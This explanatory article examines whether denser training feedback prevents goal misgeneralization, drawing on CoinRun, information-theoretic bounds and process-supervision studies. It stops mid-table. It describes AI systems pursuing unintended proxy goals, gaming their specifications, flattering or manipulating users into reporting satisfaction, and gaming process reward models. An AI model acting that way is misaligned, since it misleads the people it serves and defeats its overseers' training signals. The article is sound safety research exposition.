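# Denser training feedback and goal misgeneralization

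## What goal misgeneralization is and why it happens

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system scores well in training, and is scored correctly, but later pursues a goal its designers did not want in situations that training did not contain. Its skills remain intact in those situations. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) produced the first experimental cases in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) added cases from other kinds of learning system and a general definition that covered them. They also introduced the name. The 2021 paper had used the term "objective robustness failures", and its expanded 2022 version adopted the new one.

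Goal misgeneralization happens, roughly, because the training feedback fits more than one goal. An obvious remedy is to give more feedback on each attempt so that fewer goals fit. To judge this remedy, we first need to define a few terms.

### Episodes, rewards and policies

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a very simple case. Its agent (a program that acts in some environment) starts in an 8-by-8 maze that contains, say, a red cross. It can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the cross earns a reward of +1, and each move that doesn't reach it earns −0.1. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the cross or has made 200 moves. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick a move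 in each situation. Training adjusts the parameters of a neural network, which are the numbers inside it, until the policy collects a lot of reward.

The training distribution is the set of situations the agent practises on, together with how often each occurs. Any other situation is off-distribution, such as a maze with a green ring beside the cross if training never included green rings. The network will still output a move there, because it outputs a move for any picture it receives, but no reward during training depended on that move. The intended policy is the one the designers want the agent to follow in both practised and unfamiliar situations.

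Outcome feedback is one score for a whole episode, such as pass or fail. Dense feedback is many signals per episode, such as a mark on each step of a solution or a written critique of it. The maze's penalty of 0.1 per move is applied at every step, but it is the same for every move, so it shows little more than how long the agent took. For language models, dense feedback often comes from a process reward model, a second model that marks the intermediate steps of their reasoning. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how autonomous language-model systems fail, such marks can reveal errors before the final answer, though the evidence comes mainly from mathematics.

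### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a small character starts at the left of a level, has to get past monsters and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the pixels of the screen as its only input. An agent that practises on a handful of levels can memorize a sequence of moves, but 100,000 levels force it to learn jumping and dodging in general. The layout varied a great deal between these levels, but the coin was always at the far right, as in the original game.

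They then tested the agent on newly generated levels with the coin at a random, reachable spot. The agent avoided the monsters as well as before, but it ran to the right-hand end of the level, where there was nothing to collect, sometimes bumping into the coin on the way and often missing it. Training had not penalized this behavior because the coin had always been at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward on every level.

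Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a program that chose randomly between moving and jumping to the right, which got it in 55.50%. The gap probably reflects the trained agent's skill at staying alive. They also recorded the agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues found similar evidence when they replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's score.

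Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. They tested them all on random coins and counted the episodes in which an agent missed the coin and ran on to the end. The count fell as the share of these levels rose, and 2% was enough to cut it to roughly a third. The reward still depended only on whether the agent got the coin, but in a few training episodes the two goals now led to different scores. In the replication, Shah and colleagues scattered coins over only the right-hand fifth of the level during training, and the resulting agent went after coins anywhere in the level.

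A single answer from a person can have a similar effect. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method to derive two candidate reward functions from unrewarded footage of the new levels, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person picked the correct one, the agent trained briefly on it, and its success rate rose to 71.70%. Part of that gain came from having the two candidates, since an agent that hedged between them without asking a person reached 65.42%.

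"Get to the end" is a loose description of what the agent had learned. The training method has two parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. For the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. If it had learned to reach the wall, it should have stopped there. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", but neither fits "get the coin".

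In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the CoinRun agent's internal features represent the coin. They trained helper programs to decide when the agent should hand over to an expert. A helper that saw the raw screen called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. A helper that saw only the agent's internal features called more often when the coin was absent, 13.4% of the time compared with 6.1% when it was present. The researchers conclude that the features do not represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, since Koch and colleagues found that the coin occasionally influenced the critic in their own agent. But the results suggest that the agent never learned to notice the coin, rather than that it saw the coin and ignored it.

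### Two settings with the same score

Shah and colleagues explain the failure as follows. A network with parameters θ computes a function from situations to actions, and training selects θ by how well that function scores on the training data. Suppose that two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, score equally well on the training data but act differently on the test data. In CoinRun, for example, θ₁ fetches the coin and θ₂ runs right. Which one training finds then depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some policies that fit the data more readily than others. It also depends on chance, such as the random numbers from which the network starts. Underspecification means that several policies score equally well in training but act differently elsewhere.

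The smallest example uses no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by adding up weights for cost, stops and flying at night, and it searches for weights that give the flight Alice chose the highest score each time. Her true weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for a night flight, but the assistant happens to find +1, −5 and +2.

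| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score, true weights | Score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First booking, chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First booking, rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First booking, rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking, chosen | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second booking, rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second booking, rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

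Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first both times, so both fit the training data perfectly. Alice chose the non-stop flight each time, so the data show that she dislikes stops but almost nothing about how she feels about price or time of day. When the assistant has to choose between two non-stop flights, a cheap one during the day and an expensive one at night, it books the expensive one.

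In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state the condition exactly for reinforcement learning. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal that calls for much the same behaviour in training. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy on that level is not optimal for the true goal. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level then falls short of the best average true reward by at most α. If training may stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one. In the original CoinRun training α was zero, and placing coins randomly in 2% of levels raised it to at most 0.02. The theorem shows that training can produce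 such a policy, but not how likely this is, because that depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

Koch and colleagues had informally described much the same conditions for the failure: training varied enough to produce robust skills, a proxy that tracks the reward during training, and a new situation in which it no longer does. They think almost any realistic task will meet the first two. They also expected, but did not test, that training favours proxies that are simpler than the true reward or that supply a signal more often.

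### What counts as a goal

Both papers rely on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. Neither claims to have found a goal written inside the network. Koch and colleagues say the failure occurs when an agent in a changed environment gets low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize something other than the reward. The 2022 version measures this appearance by comparing how probable a recorded path would be under a goal-directed agent and under a "device", a rule that only reacts to what is in front of it. In a test on a small grid, the method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to a policy being an agent when it walked reliably to the old location of a moved goal, and 0.0674 when it lost its way. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

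Shah and colleagues' definition is not restricted to reinforcement learning, and it adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform that task. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. CoinRun is a less clear case under this definition than it first looks, because an agent whose features don't encode the coin might need more than a little tuning to fetch it. The brief retraining by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a little tuning would get the agent at least part of the way.

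Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked arithmetic examples. Each example had two unknowns whose values the model had to request from the user, so all ten fit the rule "ask something first". When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8.

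### Wrong feedback and lost skill

Specification gaming also produces systems with unintended goals, but there the feedback itself is wrong. If human raters prefer answers that agree with them, a model that flatters its users is doing what training rewarded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the specification as incorrect in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues point out that the training reward offers a practical way to tell the two apart, because a system that games its specification still scores highly on that reward while it misbehaves, whereas a system that has misgeneralized scores poorly. The CoinRun agent, for example, received no reward at the empty end of the level. Its reward was correct in the sense given in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025),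 because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. The same paper notes that both faults can occur together.

It can be hard to tell whether a real system's failure is goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. This could be goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues first suspect, because training may have contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, and some may well have preferred the harmful answer. Classifying the case would require knowing how they would have scored a polite refusal.

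A loss of competence is easier to recognize than goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, illustrates loss of competence with a CoinRun agent whose view is corrupted by a change in the picture's contrast. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck in one place near the top of the map. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward and would have lost nothing by standing still. The distinction matters for safety because a competent system can use everything it has learned to pursue the wrong goal, whereas the harm an incompetent one can do is mostly accidental.

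DeepMind did not design its sphere-following agent to fail, but researchers built most of the other cases, including some in mazes and gridworlds, to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. The cases are therefore little evidence of how common it is. There is also little direct evidence on whether denser feedback prevents it. Step-by-step marking helps on steps that a checker can verify locally, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds no demonstration that it detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. If all the feedback is correct, does giving more of it per episode rule out unintended policies that a single score would allow? Does it rule out the dangerous ones, which match the intended policy throughout training and depart from it afterwards?

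## The argument that more feedback leaves fewer policies

The hopeful answer to both questions is yes. It relies on the idea of a consistent set, meaning all the policies that score well on every piece of training feedback so far. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "run right" both belonged to this set. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Goal misgeneralization requires an unintended policy in the consistent set.
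2. Feedback removes policies from the consistent set.
3. Dense feedback carries more bits per episode than outcome feedback. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.
4. Dense feedback therefore removes more unintended policies over the same number of episodes.

A system that misgeneralizes must have learned a policy that did well in training, so premise 1 is nearly true by definition. But "well" can't mean "perfectly". Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. Collecting keys was not quite the same as earning reward in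 training, but it was close enough for the agent to do well there.

The rest of the argument is easier to dispute:

| Objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| Two policies can earn the same feedback on every training episode. | Premise 2: feedback removes policies |
| Feedback responds to behaviour, and different motivations can produce the same behaviour. | Premise 2: feedback removes policies |
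| Marks on successive steps can repeat one another. | Premise 3: dense feedback carries more bits |
| More marks per episode don't add the situations that training leaves out. | The conclusion: dense feedback removes more unintended policies |
| Inductive bias can lead training to an unintended policy even when few remain. | The unstated assumption that fewer unintended policies means less misgeneralization |

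### Counting the policies that remain

Let H be a finite list of |H| candidate policies, one of which is the intended policy. Suppose the feedback on each episode can take at most k values, so there are at most kⁿ possible feedback histories after n episodes. Each candidate would produce one of these histories if it were the intended policy, so the histories sort the candidates into at most kⁿ groups. At least one group must be of average size or larger, so it contains at least |H|/kⁿ candidates that the feedback can't distinguish. The bound still holds if the trainer chooses each episode based on earlier feedback, because the feedback on each episode can still take at most k values.

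There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that choose left or right in each of 20 situations. If an episode presents one situation and the feedback is "right" or "wrong", then k is 2, and it takes at least 20 episodes to guarantee that only one policy remains. If an episode runs through ten situations and the feedback marks each choice separately, the feedback carries ten independent bits, so k is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and two episodes are enough.

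The contrast is starker if the ten-situation episode gets a single mark, a pass if all ten choices are right and a fail otherwise. A learner that guesses passes once in 1,024 attempts on average, and each fail rules out only one of the 1,024 combinations. An episode therefore yields about 0.01 bits on average, compared with ten bits when each choice is marked separately.

A pass-or-fail score carries a full bit only when the two results are equally likely. If a system passes 1% of the time, a pass is rare and carries log₂(100), or about 6.64 bits, while a fail carries only about 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per episode. If the pass rate stayed at 1%, collecting 20 bits would take roughly 250 episodes, compared with 20 if the results were equally likely.

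The figure is also 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 99%. Goal misgeneralization involves competent systems, which pass most of their training episodes, so pass marks soon add little information about which goal the designers intended. The same happens to step marks once the system takes nearly every step correctly.

Ten marks also carry ten bits only if they are independent. Suppose that every step after the first mistake in a solution counts as wrong. The ten marks then show only where the first mistake came, if there was one. That makes 11 possible patterns, or about 3.5 bits, so the minimum rises from two episodes to six, which is still far fewer than 20.

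The bound is a lower limit on how many policies can remain. Raising k reduces this limit, but the actual number can stay well above it. For example, if the policies also have to choose left or right in a twenty-first situation that never comes up in training, two of them remain however large k is.

### How many bits an episode carries

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman at Thinking Machines Lab, derives a similar limit for language models trained with policy gradients, a common family of training methods. The model attempts a problem by producing a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training method then makes the whole attempt more or less probable according to one number, the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than average. The attempt determines the direction in which the parameters move, whatever the reward function is, so the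 update can carry information about the reward function only through the advantage. If the advantage can take B values, the update carries at most log₂B bits of this information, regardless of the size of the model or the length of the attempt.

Schulman says these bits identify which of a set of possible reward functions is the real one, or equivalently which class of policies is optimal, so they play the same role as the feedback in the counting bound. In one of the lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, it received at most about 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so at the same rate it could have learned at most 5.3 million bits from its scores, which is less than a megabyte.

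The limit applies only to policy gradients with a single score at the end of each episode. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by Kevin Lu, describes a method in which a stronger teacher model grades every token the student writes. Lu estimates that the bits per episode then grow in proportion to the number of tokens. He compares this to learning chess from a coach who grades each move, rather than only hearing who won each game.

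Outcome feedback also provides less information per token as tasks get longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that it provides less than one bit per million generated tokens on long pass-or-fail tasks. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training models with written feedback for each reasoning step, notes that solutions with quite different logical errors all receive the same zero, which doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong or why.

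These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and there are several reasons to think that dense feedback falls well short of its limit. One of Lu's examples shows how much the information in token grades can overlap. The question was how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan, and the student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began this approach but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before.

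If denser rewards write more information into a model, as the estimates suggest, a small set of adjustable parameters should eventually run out of capacity. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026) by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with one reward per answer, per step or per token, and varying the number of adjustable parameters. Adjusting only the smallest set worked about as well as adjusting the whole model under all three rewards. Models may therefore absorb far fewer bits than the feedback nominally contains. But each run covered only 1,600 attempts, so the smallest set may simply have had capacity left.

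The content of the bits also matters, because a method with more bits can teach less of what the trainer cares about. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why outcome-based training often brings large gains within ten steps, although it supplies hardly any bits. Training a model to reproduce its own successful attempts supplies a signal on every token, yet works less well. The explanation, which the author calls speculative, is that a pass-or-fail bit is entirely about success at the task, whereas most token-level bits are about incidental wording. Marks from a teacher or a checker should be more relevant, since they at least concern the quality of each step.

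As evidence for the hopeful argument, Lu's main measurement has a similar limitation. The lab first trained a model with outcome feedback, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's performance in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. This is good evidence that dense feedback speeds up learning. But the teacher had only the original model's knowledge and the pass-or-fail scores to learn from, so its grades couldn't add any other information about the intended policy. If the teacher had picked up an unintended goal, token-by-token grading would have taught the copy that goal faster too.

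### The contrast with evolution

People who emphasize dense feedback are often responding to an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans use contraception. By analogy, an AI system trained for one goal may come to pursue another. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, this comparison is the main argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for thinking that current alignment methods will fail. The essay proposes selective breeding as a closer parallel to training a model for a particular task, because a breeder, unlike nature, decides which traits to select for.

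Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the evolutionary analogy more thoroughly. He argues that evolution shaped the brain's reward circuitry over many generations but never trained any individual human, and that each person learns from their own experiences. When someone eats ice cream, the circuitry delivers a reward, which makes them more likely to eat it again. Pope sees no misgeneralization here, because the person learned to do exactly what was rewarded. Developers choose an AI system's training data and the reward for each action, so they can correct a misplaced reward or supply different experiences, which evolution could not do during a person's lifetime. For an AI system to acquire a bad habit the way people acquired a taste for ice cream, its developers would have to reward that habit in training.

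This is a fair point about ice cream, but it doesn't address failures like CoinRun's, where nobody rewarded the agent for running past a coin. Pope distinguishes misgeneralization caused by misleading correlations from behaviour that training rewards directly, and the contrast with evolution doesn't show that the first kind is rare. The point is also mostly about control over training, which includes the choice of situations as well as the density of the feedback.

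Being able to step in doesn't always help in time either. The forum page *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* describes an agent that kept learning while it harvested trees. It learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped the trees out, although the best policy was to let them regrow. The trees eventually came back and the agent recovered. According to the page, the agent would never have recovered in a version where they couldn't grow back.

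Human feedback is denser than evolution's, but how much denser depends on which kinds of feedback are compared. Reproductive success, measured in grandchildren, takes something like fifty years to observe, while developers might judge a system on its conduct over several months. That period is roughly a hundred times shorter, and an AI system can do a great deal of thinking in it. The gap is far larger if developers evaluate every step, but they may not be able to keep doing so. *Quick takes on AI is easy to control* objects that the optimistic case assumes that today's density of human feedback will continue. This assumption becomes less reliable the longer a system works on its own. For example, a system gets only one bit of feedback a month if developers judge a month-long project solely on whether it succeeded.

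A commenter on the tree-harvesting page makes a more direct case for density, and suggests that the known examples of goal misgeneralization all had much sparser feedback "from anything approaching a true objective". This fits CoinRun, where the only reward came at the end of a level, but it fits Gopher less well, because the ten worked examples in Gopher's prompt spelled out every line of the exchange and the model still learned to ask a needless question. Even in CoinRun, placing coins at random in 2% of levels removed most of the failures without making the feedback denser. Sparse feedback may well make misgeneralization more likely, but its presence in a few examples, most of which researchers built on purpose, is weak evidence that it is the cause.

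Density could also affect how strongly training favours proxies. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour those that supply a signal more often than the intended objective does. Their example, also from evolution, is that people care about food and love, which they encounter all the time, more than about maximizing the number of their descendants. An optimist could argue that if feedback on the intended goal comes at every step, a proxy no longer has the advantage of being the only frequent signal.

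But this argument differs from the one about counting policies, because it concerns which of the policies that fit the feedback are easiest to learn. It could be right even if denser feedback ruled out none of them. It could also fail where denser feedback reinforces a proxy goal. In the maze with keys and chests, feedback on each useful step would have rewarded the agent for picking up keys, and because keys were scarce in training, that reward would always have been correct during training.

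### How many bits a safe goal might need

Dense feedback may not carry enough information to make an objective safe, even if it carries thousands of times more usable bits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a lower bound on the information designers must supply. In its model, the designers have a true reward function, r\*, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. They convey some information about r\*, and the agent ends up with a proxy reward function, r̂. The agent, which fully knows how its environment works, then chooses a policy that maximizes r̂.

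The definition of catastrophe rests on two baselines. One is the best expected result from a policy that someone picks in ignorance of both the environment and the designers' wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the best expected result, V̄, from expertly maximizing a reward function that has nothing to do with what the designers want. In the cases that worry Marklund and colleagues, the second baseline is far worse than the first, because a highly capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, set between the two. To stay at or above the threshold on average, the proxy must satisfy

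I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, σ̄ measures how much the result of pursuing an unrelated goal varies. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are those of two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. When p is small, the designers need to specify many safe outcomes, because most of those they name will turn out to be impossible.

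With made-up values of 0.5 for V† and 0.001 for V̄ + σ̄/2, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designers must supply about 4 million bits. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Dense feedback would supply far less. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes had run to 10,000 tokens, and every token had provided a full bit about the true reward, the total would still have been under seven gigabytes.

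The terabyte estimate is probably too pessimistic. It takes terabytes to describe a long record of events completely, but picking out a safe one takes that much only if almost all conceivable records are unsafe. The basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters with the same value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the clusters could be about as hard to attain as single outcomes. That seems unlikely for broad clusters, because a cluster such as "the power stays on" contains many outcomes, and an agent can attain the cluster even if it can't attain any particular outcome in it.

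The bound also concerns agents that faithfully maximize a wrong objective, which is different from goal misgeneralization, and it may not hold if the proxy is a learned goal. The theorem assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy carries no information about the agent's environment. A goal learned by training in an environment can break this assumption. For example, the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right reflected where the coins were in its levels. For a language model, the count of bits would also have to include what the model learned about human preferences from its initial training on text, which could be far more than the later feedback supplies. Finally, the theorem would apply only if the trained system pursued a fixed goal over outcomes with great competence. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether systems that stop learning before release do this.

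## What step-by-step feedback has been shown to change

Process supervision is the best-studied kind of dense feedback for language models that reason in writing. A person or a program judges each step of a solution, and training favours solutions whose steps are all sound. This rules out one group of policies that are consistent with outcome feedback, those that reach right answers by wrong reasoning.

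Suppose a model simplifies fractions by crossing out any digit that appears both above and below the line. It turns 16/64 into 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, and the same trick gives the right answer for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If training contained only these four fractions, outcome feedback would mark every answer correct. The model would then reduce 13/39 to 1/9, when the answer is 1/3. Someone marking the steps would reject the trick at the first fraction, even though the answer is right. Here, denser feedback catches an error that outcome feedback would catch only with a wider range of training problems. This works only because the model writes the bad step down.

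People can't mark every step of the millions of attempts a model makes in training, so they mark a sample. Developers then train a process reward model to predict the marks. The reward model can supply rewards during reinforcement learning or pick the best of many attempts at the same problem.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the version that relied most on outcomes, the model saw five worked examples and then wrote 96 attempts at each training problem. The researchers trained the model on the attempts that ended in the right number, then repeated the cycle. In the version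 that relied most on process, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

They also trained two kinds of reward model to choose among attempts at test time. An outcome reward model learned to predict whether an attempt would end in the right answer. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before it counted as correct and every later step as incorrect, which produced 9,856 step labels.

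| Training | How the final attempt was chosen | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

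The two training methods produced almost the same number of right answers, but the model trained on final answers used faulty reasoning to reach them much more often. One problem asked how many face masks a man used every two days if he used six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer of 12.

The size of the gap is uncertain because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. For the model that imitated human solutions, the range was 4.8% to 18.0%. That model also had whole solutions to copy, so the two models differed in more than the density of their feedback. The last two rows of the table better isolate the effect of the step marks, and they differ by less than one percentage point.

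One reason for the small difference is that the outcome reward model had largely learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, on which it was trained, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they trained the model with this reward model's scores instead of checking its final answers directly, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Outcome feedback was therefore compatible with two rules, judging the steps or judging the answer, and inductive bias led the reward model to the better one. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other tasks bad conduct can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are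 satisfied.

The models were also tested on pre-algebra problems from a different, harder collection. All got between 60% and 70% of them wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of feedback.

### Grading solutions to harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The training set held about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had wrong final answers but high scores from the process reward model in use at the time, so the model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each.

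Lightman and colleagues' reward model estimates the probability that every step of a solution is correct by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. They used these scores to choose among many solutions that a fixed version of GPT-4 wrote for each problem, not to train a policy. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems, well above the results for the outcome reward model and majority voting.

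This comparison was uneven, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large process reward model stood in for the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of marks:

- a check of the final answer;
- a single pass or fail from the large model, which could fail a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning;
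- the large model's marks on each step.

Giving each whole solution a single pass or fail worked noticeably better than checking only its final answer, and marking each step worked better still. The single pass or fail helped by catching bad reasoning behind right answers, and it needed no extra marks per solution. Marking each step helped further by showing where a solution went wrong.

Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution, so for a fully correct solution the step marks gave the same information as a reliable mark for the whole solution. The advantage of process supervision in this experiment therefore came from solutions that contained mistakes, and a system that misgeneralizes may make hardly any mistakes in training.

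Lightman and colleagues also tested their large reward models on about 230 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics-competition exams, all released after the model's original training text was collected. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the process reward model picked a right answer for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The gap between the two reward models was widest in calculus, at 86.7% against 68.9%, and narrowest in the competition questions, at 53.2% against 49.1%. This is decent evidence that a reward model trained on step-by-step feedback judges solutions to new questions well, though the uneven training sets affect this result too. The questions were also fairly similar to the training problems, and the test doesn't show how a policy trained with that reward model would behave.

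### Process supervision in 2025 and 2026

Having people mark each step is expensive, and much of the later work tries to replace them. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced an influential method for marking steps without human annotators. A model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step's mark depends on how many of the continuations reach the right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that such marks remain tied to the final answer. They can therefore miss the policies that process supervision is supposed to exclude. If a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, its continuations will reach 1/4, and the bad step will get a good mark. The survey also reports that these automatic marks can be less reliable than marks from people or from language models asked to judge the steps.

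Formal checking avoids this problem where available. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to label steps, then uses those labels to train a verifier that reads ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with checks derived from what each operation should take in and return.

Researchers have also used step marking outside mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols in biology and cites similar work in medicine. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies it to systems that look up documents as they reason, where a marker must check the evidence for a step as well as its logic. It describes existing research as still concentrated on formal reasoning. Even within mathematics, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), process reward models typically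 failed to generalize to problems harder than those in the two standard collections, and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step.

Final-answer rewards remain common for mathematics and code because a program can easily check the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as harder to collect and easier to exploit if they are badly specified. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to score well on a process reward model without reasoning any better. That would be specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, since the feedback would be wrong. But it limits how far developers can rely on dense feedback, and ensuring that all the feedback is correct gets harder as more steps are marked.

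### Dense and sparse rewards under changed conditions

Three recent experiments compare denser with sparser feedback, then test the trained system in changed conditions. Their results differ, as do the likely explanations.

The clearest result in favour of denser feedback comes from robotics. In *SA-VLA*, Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) took a model that had already learned from demonstrations to control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The sparse reward came only when the arm completed the task. The dense reward added credit at every step for bringing the gripper closer to the object, then for bringing the object closer to its destination, and finally for moving the gripper away.

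In tests with altered camera angles and starting positions, the arm succeeded 83.0% of the time after training with the dense reward and 77.5% with the sparse one. The model had practised on a small sample of these alterations, and each setting had only two training runs. The same design without any reinforcement learning had already reached 83.25%, so the dense reward seems mainly to have prevented the damage that sparse-reward training did to existing abilities. Pan and colleagues similarly think that sparse rewards make the updates erratic and encourage the model to rely on visual cues that don't carry over to new views.

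Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Sparse to Dense* that dense rewards worked best after an initial period of sparse ones. They compared this sequence with sparse rewards alone and dense rewards alone. In one test, agents trained with two of a maze's three goals had to find their way to any of the three. The table below gives their performance scores, and its last column shows the best result among several times for switching to dense rewards.

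| Goal | Only sparse | Only dense | Sparse, then dense |
|---|---|---|---|
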